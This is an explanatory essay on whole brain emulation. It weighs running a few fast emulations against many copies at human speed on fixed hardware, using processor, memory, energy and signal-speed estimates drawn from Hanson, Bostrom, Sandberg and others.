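# A few fast brain emulations or many at human speed: how to spend a fixed amount of computing hardware

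## The choice between speed and copies

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Because an emulation is software, its owner could run it faster or slower than a living brain, and could run several copies at once. With a fixed amount of hardware, the owner must trade speed against copies, and can use all the machines to run one emulation fast or spread them over many that think at ordinary human speed. The total amount of thinking may be the same either way, but the results may differ. The difference would matter most to someone short of time, such as a government that had emulation before its rivals and wanted to use it for weapons research.

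### What an emulation is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the founding technical study. Emulation copies intelligence without necessarily explaining it. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the procedure as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

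A faithful emulation matches what a brain does by reproducing the causes inside it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which only matches what the brain does. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. Anyone who wanted a physicist's help with a new problem would need the emulation, since no record of the physicist's past work contains the answer.

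No emulation of a human exists. Zanichelli and colleagues consider work on human brain emulation to be at the proof-of-concept stage, and the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses (the connections between nerve cells) measures about one cubic millimetre. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but they drew its individual synapses at random and held them fixed, so the model reproduces no person and cannot learn. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026), a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

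An emulation could run at any speed because the biological time it simulates is separate from the time the computer takes to simulate it. At each moment the emulation consists of a very long list of numbers, such as the voltage of every modelled neuron and the strength of every synapse. The computer calculates what those numbers will be a moment later, stores the new values and starts again. The biological time between two updates is called the time step. A common choice is 0.1 milliseconds, so 10,000 updates make up one second of the emulated person's life. If the computer takes ten seconds to calculate those updates, the person lives at a tenth of human speed. If it takes a tenth of a second, the person lives at ten times human speed. Both speeds would feel the same to the person, because the same updates produce their sense of time and everything else they experience. They could detect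 the speed only by observing something outside the emulation, such as a wall clock or a colleague's face on a screen.

Copying is even simpler, because the list of numbers is a file that the owner can load onto a second machine. Hanson (2016) points out in *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, that the new emulation starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the old one, and that the two diverge as their experiences differ. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, whereas copying an emulated expert requires only a spare computer.

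### The trade

Two kinds of time need separate names. Wall-clock time is time as it passes in the outside world, and subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it. The speed factor, s, is the ratio between them:

s = subjective time ÷ wall-clock time

At s = 1 an emulation lives at human speed, and at s = 1,000 it lives a thousand days between one midnight and the next. The number of copies, N, is the number of emulations running at the same time. Multiplying the two gives the thinking budget, C, the person-years of thought that the hardware yields per calendar year:

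N × s = C

Suppose the hardware gives C = 1,000, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic rather than as an estimate of what a real machine could reach. The owner can then choose any row of this table.

| Copies (N) | Speed factor (s) | Subjective time each copy lives in a calendar year | Wall-clock time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 100 | 10 | 10 years | 36.5 days |
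| 10 | 100 | 100 years | 3.65 days |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 years | 8.8 hours |

Every row of the table contains 1,000 person-years of thought. The table is based on the assumption that running one emulation ten times as fast takes the same hardware as running ten at the original speed, which Hanson expects to hold roughly over a wide range of speeds.

The rows differ in how much of the thinking can happen in sequence. If a problem has ten steps, each of which takes one person a year and needs the result of the step before, a single emulation at s = 1,000 finishes all ten in under four days. A thousand copies at human speed take ten years, because only one copy can work at a time and the other 999 have nothing to do.

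After one calendar year, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed has a thousand years of work in a single memory, or as much of it as a human brain can hold. It can connect something it tried in its second decade with something it noticed in its fifth. Each of a thousand copies running at human speed has only one year of new experience, and they have to learn from each other by talking and reading, which takes up some of their thinking time. But the copies can try a thousand approaches without knowing which ones the others have given up on, whereas a single mind's early discouragements affect everything it tries later.

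One emulation running at a thousand times human speed can do at least as well as a thousand copies at human speed, even on work that divides perfectly into separate jobs. Suppose each option is given a thousand unrelated jobs of one person-year each. The copies take one job apiece and finish them all at the end of the year. The fast emulation does the jobs in turn, completing one every 8.8 hours, and also finishes at the end of the year. On work where each step depends on the one before, the fast emulation finishes far sooner, because the copies cannot do the steps at the same time. If research required only thought, and a mind could work for a thousand years without getting worse at it, there would be no reason to run copies until one emulation had reached the highest speed the machine allowed. The case for copies therefore depends on how real machines, research and minds fall short of those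 conditions.

An owner could also switch from one row to another partway through a project. Hanson expects emulations to change speed by changing hardware, and notes that one emulation can be prepared for a job and then copied, so the preparation need not be repeated for each copy. With C = 1,000, the owner could give a single emulation ten subjective years of study in less than four days at s = 1,000, then run a thousand copies of the resulting specialist at human speed for the rest of the year. If the owner had started with a thousand copies at human speed, each would have completed only a tenth of that study by the end of the year.

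### Bostrom's two forms of superintelligence

The best-known statement of the two modes is in the third chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which classifies the ways an intellect could far surpass the human one. The EA Forum's reference entry *Speed superintelligence*, based on that chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as one that "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. Bostrom imagines such a mind watching a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet in slow motion, in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) reproduces.

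The EA Forum defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general fields vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. It does best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Bostrom also describes a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Speeding up or copying a person does not directly produce one, so it falls outside the trade between the number of copies, N, and their speed, s.

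Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligence do not correspond exactly to the two ends of the table, because he sets a different standard for each. He compares a speed superintelligence with a single human mind, and one emulation at s = 1,000 easily meets that standard. A collective superintelligence has to outperform every existing organisation, and science already employs millions of people. A thousand copies at human speed would be a smaller staff than that of a large national laboratory. Even though they could all be copies of the same first-rate person, they would fall far short of a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. His terms are useful names for two ways to use hardware, but they do not imply that the same amount of hardware would give equal power either way.

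Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could eventually develop the others, so they can all achieve the same things indirectly but differ in what they can achieve directly. An owner with a deadline therefore has to consider what each form can do immediately, while one with unlimited time could start with any of them.

### A state with a short lead

A state that got emulation first would have such a deadline. Its lead would last until a rival, working in wall-clock time, built its own emulations or caught up some other way. During a lead of length L, the state gets C × L person-years of thought in either mode, but the longest chain of thought it can complete is s × L. With C = 1,000 and a lead of six months, both modes yield 500 person-years. The fast emulation can spend them on one line of reasoning 500 years long, while the 1,000 copies can each reason for six months.

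The state would probably not know how long its lead was, and this affects the choice even when the work divides perfectly. In the example of the thousand separate one-year jobs, if the rival catches up after six months, the fast emulation has finished about 500 jobs, while the copies have half finished all thousand. If the fast emulation's employers ordered the jobs sensibly, the finished ones are also the most important.

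The state could not easily escape this choice by buying more machines. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips as powerful as an Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, with 20,000 as the central figure. It estimates the world's stock of AI computing at the end of 2026 as equivalent to about 40 million such chips. A budget of C = 1,000 would therefore occupy half of that stock, and one per cent of it would support about twenty emulations. These are rough calculations about a technology that does not exist, and a way of modelling neurons that needed less computation would change them a good deal. But if they are anywhere near right, the first state to have emulation would be choosing between a small team at human speed and one or two faster emulations, and it could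 not build enough new chip factories within a lead of some months to change that.

The same essay disputes that a state would gain much from emulation. It predicts that artificial general intelligence will arrive well before the first human emulation and do the same intellectual work far more cheaply. If so, hardly anyone would use scarce hardware to run emulated weapons scientists. The choice between speed and copies would matter only if emulation came early or its owner had a particular reason to want human minds.

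A weapons programme also requires a lot of physical work. People have to machine parts, mix materials and run tests, and running the emulations faster doesn't speed up any of this. During a one-week test, an emulation at s = 1,000 lives through 19 years.

The simple arithmetic favours speed, but it leaves most of the practical questions open. Does one emulation at s = 1,000 need no more processors, memory and energy than a thousand at human speed? Where do the thousandfold and millionfold speedups in the literature come from, and does the time signals take to cross a machine limit the speed of a single brain, however much hardware is added? How would someone who experiences months between asking a question and getting an answer work with human colleagues, supervisors and instruments? How much of a research project can copies do in parallel, and how much has to happen in sequence? How would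 centuries of subjective work affect a mind, and how would a project fare if its thousand researchers all had the same blind spots? Taking all of this into account, which mode would finish a weapon sooner, and what would have to be different for the other to be faster?

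## What speed and copies cost in processors, memory and energy

One emulation at a thousand times human speed costs the same as a thousand at human speed only if processing is all the owner pays for. The owner also needs memory to hold each emulation's state and electricity to run and cool the chips. These costs change differently as the owner adds speed or copies.

Processing rises with the thinking budget, N × s. A computer does the same number of updates whether it gives ten seconds of life to one copy or one second each to ten copies. Memory rises with N alone. An emulation at s = 1,000 has the same number of neurons and synapses as one at s = 1, so the computer stores the same set of numbers and overwrites them more often. A thousand copies need a thousand sets because the copies soon diverge. Energy rises in proportion to processing if every operation uses the same amount, but an operation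 uses more energy on a chip with a higher clock speed (the number of elementary steps the chip makes per second).

Leaving energy aside, the cost of running N emulations at speed s for a given time is

cost = N × (M + P × s)

where M is the price of memory for one emulation and P is the price of processing for one emulation at human speed. Because N × s = C, the cost also equals N × M + C × P. For a fixed thinking budget the second term stays the same, and the first is smallest when N is smallest. Memory therefore always favours a few fast emulations over many slow ones. How strongly it does so depends on the ratio of M to P, and published estimates of that ratio differ enormously.

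### Why cost is nearly proportional to speed

Hanson expects processing to be the main cost of running an emulation, and thinks the total cost is probably proportional to speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. His reason is that the brain's neurons all work in parallel, and each changes slowly compared with an electronic circuit. Suppose a machine has 1,000 processors, each simulating 86 million neurons. If the owner adds 9,000 more, each processor has only 8.6 million neurons to simulate and finishes a time step in a tenth of the time. The emulation then runs ten times as fast on ten times the hardware, so a subjective year costs the same at either speed.

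Cost stops being proportional to speed at both ends of the range. At the fast end, dividing the brain among more processors eventually stops adding speed, because signals take time to cross the machine and some steps in simulating a neuron must happen in order. After that, the owner can gain speed only by using faster circuits, and each extra one per cent of speed adds more than one per cent to the cost. This premium grows without limit as the emulation approaches the highest speed the technology allows. *Scales*, the chapter on speed in Hanson's book, introduces the term "top cheap" speed for the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional.

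At low speeds, the extra cost per unit of work comes from memory, because halving an emulation's speed halves the cost of processing but doesn't change the cost of memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, explains how Hanson used this to estimate the slowest speed that makes economic sense. Halving the speed saves nearly half the money while processing is most of the cost, but little once memory is most of it. The slowest speed worth choosing is therefore about where the two costs are equal, at s = M ÷ P.

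Hanson used AI Impacts' figures for the brain's memory and computing capacity to estimate that this speed is between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. An emulation that slow would take about 300 years to experience one second. If the middle estimate is right, memory adds almost nothing to the cost of hardware at any speed a researcher would work at, so doubling the speed of the emulations halves the number of copies the same hardware can run.

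The estimate assumes that the prices of memory and processing will keep falling at similar rates. The history of supercomputers gives some reason to doubt this. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with El Capitan, an American machine from 2024. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory, so it has about 80 times less memory per unit of processing power. These are quantities rather than prices, and the builders chose them to suit other kinds of work. But even if relative prices shifted that much, Hanson's middle estimate would rise only to about one hundred-millionth of human speed.

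### What one emulation needs at human speed

The 2026 essay by LessWrong user djbinder on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition gives a very different result, with memory already the largest cost at human speed. The calculation starts from an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues that a human-scale simulation needs about 10 billion billion (10^19) arithmetic operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory. Their data repository gives a more exact figure of 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second.

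That figure is for a moderately detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments with their own voltages and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens depending on how recently it was active. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron, so the synapses account for 98 per cent of the operations. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second. Its advertised speed is much higher, but that speed is for the dense matrix multiplication used by AI models, which is little help in simulating a brain. Dividing 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second by 67 trillion gives about 209,000 chips.

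In practice, this method needs even more chips, because a processor can work only as fast as memory supplies it with data. If the machine reads every synapse at every time step, it spends most of its time waiting for data, which raises djbinder's estimate to between 400,000 and a million chips. The model also leaves out long-term learning. A person emulated this way could form no new memories and would be useless as a researcher after a few minutes. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles the operations, to 3 × 10^19 a second, and brings the memory required to about 5 petabytes.

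Skipping updates in which nothing happens reduces computation the most. Neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9 per cent of time steps no signal reaches a given synapse. Between signals, each number that describes a synapse decays along a known curve. The computer therefore does not need to update the synapse until a signal arrives, when it can calculate all the decay since the last signal at once. This method, called event-driven simulation, takes about 100 operations per signal, while updating the synapse at every step takes 80,000 operations a second. For a synapse that receives one signal a second, that is an 800-fold reduction.

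The emulation as a whole gains much less, because neurons still need updating at every step and graphics chips are slow at fetching records scattered around their memory. The essay allows for a 10- to 50-fold gain, with 25 as the central value. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers then roughly doubles the number of operations each chip can do per second. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings from event-driven simulation, but warn that the savings shrink in dense, highly active networks and that few existing programs support the method. They describe a 2024 human-scale simulation with simplified neurons that used about 14,000 graphics processors and still ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

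After these savings, processing needs only several thousand chips, so the number the owner needs depends on memory capacity. The machine has to keep every synapse in fast memory, even when no signal is arriving. With long-term learning, this takes 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The essay's central figure of 20,000 chips per emulation is based on this memory requirement. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that many chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker.

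The author says the ideas are their own but that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the derivation. Some of the derivation is shaky. The central figure of 20,000 chips assumes that an emulation can do without many of its weakest synapses, which nobody has shown for a detailed brain model. Without that assumption the figure is 40,000 or more. The appendix also counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, by halving the number of operations and then doubling the speed of the chip, and so arrives at about 5,000 chips' worth of processing. Counting it once gives about 9,000. Memory still needs more chips than processing does, but the processors have less spare capacity than the appendix suggests.

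### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips of this class, as many as xAI's Colossus cluster had when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote about it. Each emulation needs 20,000 chips for its memory and the equivalent of 9,000 for its processing at human speed. The same chips supply both, so a plan fits if neither total exceeds 100,000.

| Copies (N) | Speed factor (s) | Chips needed for memory | Chips needed for processing | Thinking budget (C) |
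|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 22,500 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 120,000 | 27,000 | Does not fit |
| 5 | 1 | 100,000 | 45,000 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 200,000 | 90,000 | Does not fit |
| 5 | 2 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 40,000 | 90,000 | 10 |

Five emulations fill the memory. Slowing them to half speed leaves more than three-quarters of the processing capacity idle but doesn't make room for a sixth, because each still occupies 20,000 chips' worth of memory. Running them at twice human speed uses idle processors and produces ten person-years of thinking per calendar year instead of five. The rent stays the same, so an hour of thought costs $20,000 instead of $40,000.

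The owner pays for more electricity, but this is a small part of the total cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $1,400 an hour before cooling, compared with $40,000 an hour in rent.

Speeding up an emulation takes almost no extra hardware until a little over twice human speed, when the processors are fully busy. Beyond that, doubling the speed halves the number of emulations the hardware can run, as Hanson expects, and two emulations at s = 5 do as much thinking as five at s = 2. Signal delay would prevent the owner from running emulations much faster than s = 5, since djbinder estimates that current connections between chips allow at most about five times human speed.

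Traffic between memory and processors could use up the spare capacity sooner. By the appendix's figures, an event-driven emulation at human speed moves about 11 petabytes of data a second. Twenty thousand H100s can deliver about 60 petabytes a second if the data is read in order, but only 6 to 18 if it is as scattered as synapse records are. Removing weak synapses would reduce the traffic somewhat. On these numbers, doubling the speed at no extra rent is plausible, but a machine built from these chips might also not reach human speed.

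In this example, the total amount of thinking the hardware yields depends on how fast the emulations run, whereas the usual picture of the trade treats it as fixed. The 100,000 chips yield 5 person-years of thinking a year if the state runs every emulation at human speed, and perhaps 10 if it accepts a modest speedup. To run ten emulations at human speed, the state would have to buy another 100,000 chips.

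### Why the two estimates disagree

In the example, memory and processing balance at about twice human speed, whereas Hanson's middle estimate of the balance point is one ten-billionth of human speed. Much of this gap probably comes from basing the two figures on different kinds of memory. An emulation that takes 300 years to live a second can be stored on hard disks, and Grace mentions their price as one of the clues behind Hanson's estimate. An emulation at human speed has to access each synapse about once a second on average, which requires expensive memory right beside the processors. Hanson's figure is best applied to the cost of keeping a retired emulation running very slowly, and has little bearing on the cost of employing a researcher at human speed.

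The cost of additional copies also depends on the chip's design. An H100 comes with a fixed amount of memory, so an owner who wants more memory has to buy more processors. Hanson expects emulations to run on specialised hardware, which could have more memory per processor. That would make additional copies cheaper, but not in time to help a state with a lead of a few months.

The biggest uncertainty is how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap that run from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level of detail. They add that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. If neurons needed 500 compartments instead of five, and processing rose in proportion, updating the neurons alone would take about 230,000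 chips at human speed. Memory would grow much less, because most of it holds synapses. Processing would then need more chips than memory at any speed above about a tenth of human speed, so two emulations at human speed would need about the same amount of hardware as one at double speed. The single fast emulation's smaller memory would give it an advantage only if fairly simple neurons are good enough.

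### Sharing memory among copies

Two copies of an emulation are identical at the moment of copying, so the computer may not need to store everything twice. When one program splits into two, operating systems let both use the same stored data and make a separate version of an item only when one program changes it. The owner of several emulations could try the same method if they all ran on the same chips. The memory saved would depend on how much of an emulated brain stays the same as it works.

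Once two copies see or hear different things, the voltages of their neurons and the momentary states of their synapses diverge within a fraction of a second. The long-term strengths of synapses, which probably store most of what a person learns, change over minutes and hours. The wiring between neurons changes over days and weeks as synapses form and disappear.

Wiring is the easiest part for copies to share, but it takes up little of the memory. The byte counts in djbinder's appendix imply that the address of the neuron at the other end of a synapse takes 4 of the 21 to 26 bytes stored per synapse. Sharing the addresses would reduce the memory needed for each additional copy by 15 to 19 per cent. In the example with 100,000 chips, that is not quite enough to fit a sixth emulation.

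Sharing the long-term strengths as well would save more memory at first. The computer could store one common set, plus a list for each copy of the synapses that had changed. Each entry has to identify the synapse as well as give its new strength, so the list becomes larger than a complete set long before every synapse has changed. The list also slows the machine down, because the processors have to check it whenever a signal arrives. The scheme would work best for short-lived copies, which an owner might create for an hour's task and then delete. A large project would most want researchers who spend months becoming experts in different parts of a weapon, and the scheme would work worst for them.

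Backups can sit on cheap disks rather than in fast memory because they aren't running. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. A state could therefore own thousands of trained specialists but have only enough fast memory to run five at a time.

### The energy cost of speed

Memory favours speed over copies, but energy can work against it. The power that an ordinary chip uses in switching is roughly

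power = K × V² × f

where V is the voltage, f is the clock speed and K depends on the circuit. If the voltage stayed the same, doubling the clock speed would double the power, and each operation would take the same energy as before. But transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, doubling the speed multiplies the power by eight, and each operation takes four times as much energy. Real chips usually do better than this over part of their range, but they also produce more heat from the same small area, and cooling limits how far an engineer can push them.

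An owner who wants a faster emulation should therefore first spread it over more chips at the same clock speed. One emulation at s = 2 on twice as many chips uses about as much energy per subjective hour as two emulations at s = 1. The energy penalty begins when adding chips no longer speeds up the emulation and only a higher clock speed will.

The penalty applies to a given type of chip, and a better type can be both faster and more energy-efficient. Senk (2026) reviews how computer engineers competed to simulate a small circuit of cortex that became a standard test. Within a few years, their simulations ran faster than real time and used much less energy than earlier ones. The circuit is a tiny part of a brain, so we can't infer much from this result about what connecting thousands of chips would require.

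Hanson expects emulations eventually to run on reversible hardware. An ordinary circuit turns the energy stored in its wires into heat whenever it switches. A reversible circuit moves electric charge gradually enough to recover most of this energy. It also runs its calculations backwards to clear away intermediate results, since erasing them would release heat. The energy lost per operation is roughly proportional to the clock speed. Hanson thinks an emulation on such hardware would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed.

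The owner of reversible hardware would have to choose a clock speed. At a slow speed each operation loses little energy, but the circuit does few operations for its rent. At a high speed the rent per operation falls and the energy per operation rises. With h for the rent of a circuit per second and e for a constant that sets the energy loss, the cost per operation is

h ÷ f + e × f

The cost per operation is lowest when hardware rent and energy contribute equally, so Hanson predicts that emulations will spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. He also expects them to be able to change speed temporarily, which by this formula would be fairly cheap. Running the hardware at twice its best clock speed halves the rent per operation and doubles the energy, so each hour of thought costs 25 per cent more. At three times the best speed, it costs 67 per cent more. A project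 could afford this for an urgent calculation, but not as its normal way of working. Engineers have so far built reversible circuits only on a small scale, so the first state to have emulation would probably use ordinary chips, for which costs rise more steeply with speed.

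## Where the thousandfold and millionfold estimates come from

The introduction to Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives two well-known speedups. Hanson estimates that hardware could plausibly run emulations at up to a million times human speed at a reasonable price. He forecasts that most emulations would choose to run at about a thousand times human speed in an economy they had largely taken over. A state with its first few emulations would not have that hardware or that economy.

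### A million from signal speed

Hanson derives the million in two ways in *Scales*. One compares how fast signals travel. Nerve fibres in the human brain carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres a second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres a second. Dividing gives

150,000,000 ÷ 120 = 1.25 million

150,000,000 ÷ 0.5 = 300 million

Hanson takes this ratio as the greatest possible speedup for an emulation that is limited by signal delay and runs on a machine the size of a brain. A machine a tenth as wide would allow ten times the speed.

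The range is wide because a single brain has both fast and slow fibres. An emulation has to reproduce them all, so the lower figure, about a million, applies to a whole brain. At ten million times human speed, the slowest fibres' signals would arrive with time to spare, but the fastest fibres' signals would take eight times too long.

The condition about size is harder to meet. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2008, starting from the delay. A signal in a fast fibre takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time. The processors of an emulation at human speed could therefore be up to 300 kilometres apart without adding any delay. This distance shrinks in proportion to speed, to 300 metres at s = 1,000 and 30 centimetres at s = 1,000,000. Circuit signals travel at half the speed of light, which reduces the distance at s = 1,000,000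 to 15 centimetres. The hardware for an emulation at that speed would have to fit in a space the size of a head, but the 20,000 H100s that djbinder estimates for one emulation would fill a large hall.

### A million from switching speed

Hanson's other derivation ignores distance and asks how quickly a computer could work out whether a neuron fires. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest circuits he cites, from a 2010 paper, switch in one and a half trillionths of a second. That is about 13 billion times faster, which he rounds to ten billion. A single switching is far too little to simulate a neuron, so the speedup depends on how many switching cycles the calculation takes. If it takes n of them in sequence, then

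s = 0.02 seconds ÷ (n × 0.0000000000015 seconds) ≈ 13 billion ÷ n

With n = 10,000, the speedup is about 1.3 million. Hanson offers 10,000 as an example, reasoning that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles. He doesn't derive it from a particular model of a neuron, and the speedup is inversely proportional to it. If the calculation took ten million cycles, the same circuits would give a speedup of about 1,300.

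The speedup depends as much on the speed of the circuits as on the number of cycles. A processor's clock has to allow time for a signal to pass through a chain of transistors, so it ticks much more slowly than a single transistor can switch. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post about AI hardware, gives the clock speed of a leading graphics chip as about a billion cycles a second. At that rate, 10,000 cycles take ten microseconds instead of 15 nanoseconds, and the speedup falls from 1.3 million to 2,000. This is close to Hanson's figure for a typical emulation, but only by coincidence, since he didn't use clock speeds to get it.

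Keith Henson, an engineer and long-time advocate of space settlement, also estimated a millionfold speedup, but he assumed much slower hardware. *Henson On Ems*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes his argument. Henson infers from human reaction times that the brain has the equivalent of a 200-hertz clock, or 200 cycles a second. Hardware with a 200-megahertz clock, which is slow for a computer, runs a million times faster. Henson's own article, *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, adds that the limit may be a hundred times higher.

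Henson's calculation works only if the computer can do in one clock tick everything a brain does in five milliseconds. If it took 10,000 ticks, as in Hanson's example, 200-megahertz hardware would run an emulation only a hundred times faster than a person. Both men arrive at a million, but their agreement isn't evidence for that figure, because Henson assumed slow hardware with almost nothing to calculate and Hanson assumed extremely fast hardware with a moderate amount to calculate.

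### Memory, communication and heat

Hanson's switching argument covers the time spent calculating but not the time spent fetching data. On the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, reading from the nearest store of data takes about 30 clock cycles, according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A program that made these slower reads one after another could fit only 29 to 50 of them into 10,000 cycles, far fewer than one for each of a neuron's roughly 2,000 synapses.

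Chips can overlap their reads, so the waits don't simply add up, but each chip can deliver only a limited amount of data per second. By djbinder's figures, 20,000 H100s might not keep up with an emulation's data traffic even at human speed. Running it a million times faster would multiply the traffic by a million and take between 12 and 37 billion H100s, at least 300 times the world's stock of AI computing. A chip designed for emulation could avoid most of this traffic by keeping each synapse's record beside the circuit that uses it, but no such chip exists for a human brain.

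Emulated neurons also have to send signals to neurons on other chips. At 1.3 million times human speed, the 20 milliseconds a neuron takes to react becomes 15 nanoseconds of wall-clock time. A signal on a circuit board travels a little over two metres in that time. Network equipment adds further delay, and djbinder estimates that present connections limit emulations to about five times human speed.

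Communication between processors was already a problem for the much smaller simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed in 2008. One ran 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. Its speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 there was an overhead of 23 per cent. The simulation took 5,942 seconds to produce one second of activity. Sandberg and Bostrom describe communication as a major bottleneck, because each neuron has so many connections.

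Hanson considers signal delay and calculation separately, but in a real machine, adding processors to speed up the calculation also makes the machine larger, so its signals have further to travel. To achieve a millionfold speedup in both, engineers would have to fit an enormous amount of processing into the volume of a brain.

They would also have to remove the heat. Hanson's millionfold estimate depends on energy and cooling being cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. Otherwise, he says, the highest economical speed could be lower. With present chips, energy and cooling are far too expensive. An emulation running at human speed needs the processing power of 9,000 H100s, which draw up to 6.3 megawatts. At a million times human speed, chips of the same efficiency would draw up to 6.3 terawatts, nearly twice the world's average electricity output.

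Henson allows each mind 20 kilowatts, about 300 million times less. He imagines each one as a ten-centimetre cube in the deep ocean, which would be cooled by a litre of water a second warming by about 5°C. The cooling arithmetic is correct, but 20 kilowatts is only a thousand times what a human brain uses, for a mind running a million times faster. Henson therefore assumes hardware a thousand times more energy-efficient than the brain. On these figures, present chips are about 300,000 times less efficient than the brain.

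### How much faster circuits could become

Better technology could relax some of these limits, and Sandberg (2018) reviews how far in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. He concludes that processing speed is still far from its physical limits, while communication speed has already reached them. Engineers can send more data at once, but it can't arrive sooner than light would.

A result in quantum mechanics, the Margolus–Levitin theorem, gives an idea of how much room is left. It sets the greatest rate at which a physical system can pass from one distinguishable state to another:

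maximum rate = 4 × E ÷ h

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant. Changes in the electrons of ordinary matter involve energies of around one electronvolt. Putting that into the formula gives about 10^15 changes a second. A fast processor today has a clock speed of about 4 × 10^9 cycles a second, so switching could in principle become about 250,000 times faster, or roughly five orders of magnitude.

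Hanson's calculation already includes much of that improvement. Its circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, over 150 times faster than the clock of a 4-gigahertz processor, so the theorem leaves room for only about another factor of 1,500. Heat would probably stop engineers well before they reached that limit. If each switching event released one electronvolt of heat, a chip with a billion switches running at the maximum rate would give off 160 kilowatts. An H100, which has about 80 billion transistors, gives off 0.7 kilowatts.

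Hanson's 1.25 million-fold speedup assumes signals travel at half the speed of light, so faster signals could at most double it. Going beyond that would require a machine smaller than a brain. If circuits become much faster, signal travel time rather than calculation will probably limit how fast an emulation can run.

Sandberg adds that better algorithms may speed up computing as much as better hardware does, but that the gain is hard to predict or bound. In Hanson's switching argument, an algorithm that simulated a firing in 1,000 cycles instead of 10,000 would raise the speedup on the same circuits from 1.3 million to 13 million. It would not shorten the time signals take to cross the machine.

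### What the thousandfold figure means

Hanson doesn't expect most emulations to run near a million times human speed, even if they can. Henson thought they would, because quick thinking is attractive and people would want to outpace each other. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson objects that running a million times faster should cost a million times more, so emulations might not be able to afford it. He adds that emulations don't reproduce through sex, so competition would favour those that spent little on it.

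His own forecast is about 1,000, within a factor of four (250 to 4,000). He gives it in *Variations*, the chapter of his book on how an emulation economy might change. His reasons concern work and cities.

Like people, emulations benefit from living close together because they can meet more potential colleagues and customers. They meet in virtual reality, so signals between them must arrive without a noticeable delay, and faster emulations notice shorter delays. According to Hanson, emulations running at a thousand times human speed can be up to 15 kilometres apart, which is enough to meet anyone in the same city. At higher speeds, part of the city would be too far away. *Variations* therefore predicts that typical speeds may slowly fall as cities grow. If the thousandfold figure were a hardware limit, it would instead rise as technology improved.

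Running much slower has a cost too, because jobs would change before a career was over. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson explained the thousand as the speed at which an emulation lives about a century while the economy doubles once. He expects an emulation economy to double roughly every month, and a month at s = 1,000 is 83 subjective years. After about a century, he thinks, emulations would have to retire. Roughly, then,

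s = length of a career ÷ time the economy takes to double

If the economy doubled every two months instead of every month, this formula would give half the speed. Hanson says today's economy doubles about every 15 years, which gives a speed of only about seven for a century-long career. Neither of his reasons for a thousandfold speed would apply to a state that had emulation first, because it would be working in an economy much like today's and would have all its emulations in one or two buildings.

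Even in Hanson's scenario, some emulations can run more than a thousand times faster than humans. In The Age of Em, bosses and software engineers run faster than other workers. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at standard values, each about eight times the one below, so that emulations can talk easily with others in the same speed class. He also suggests that a very fast individual or small team might spend a subjective lifetime building one piece of software. Such work is closer to a weapons project than to the office work of his typical emulation.

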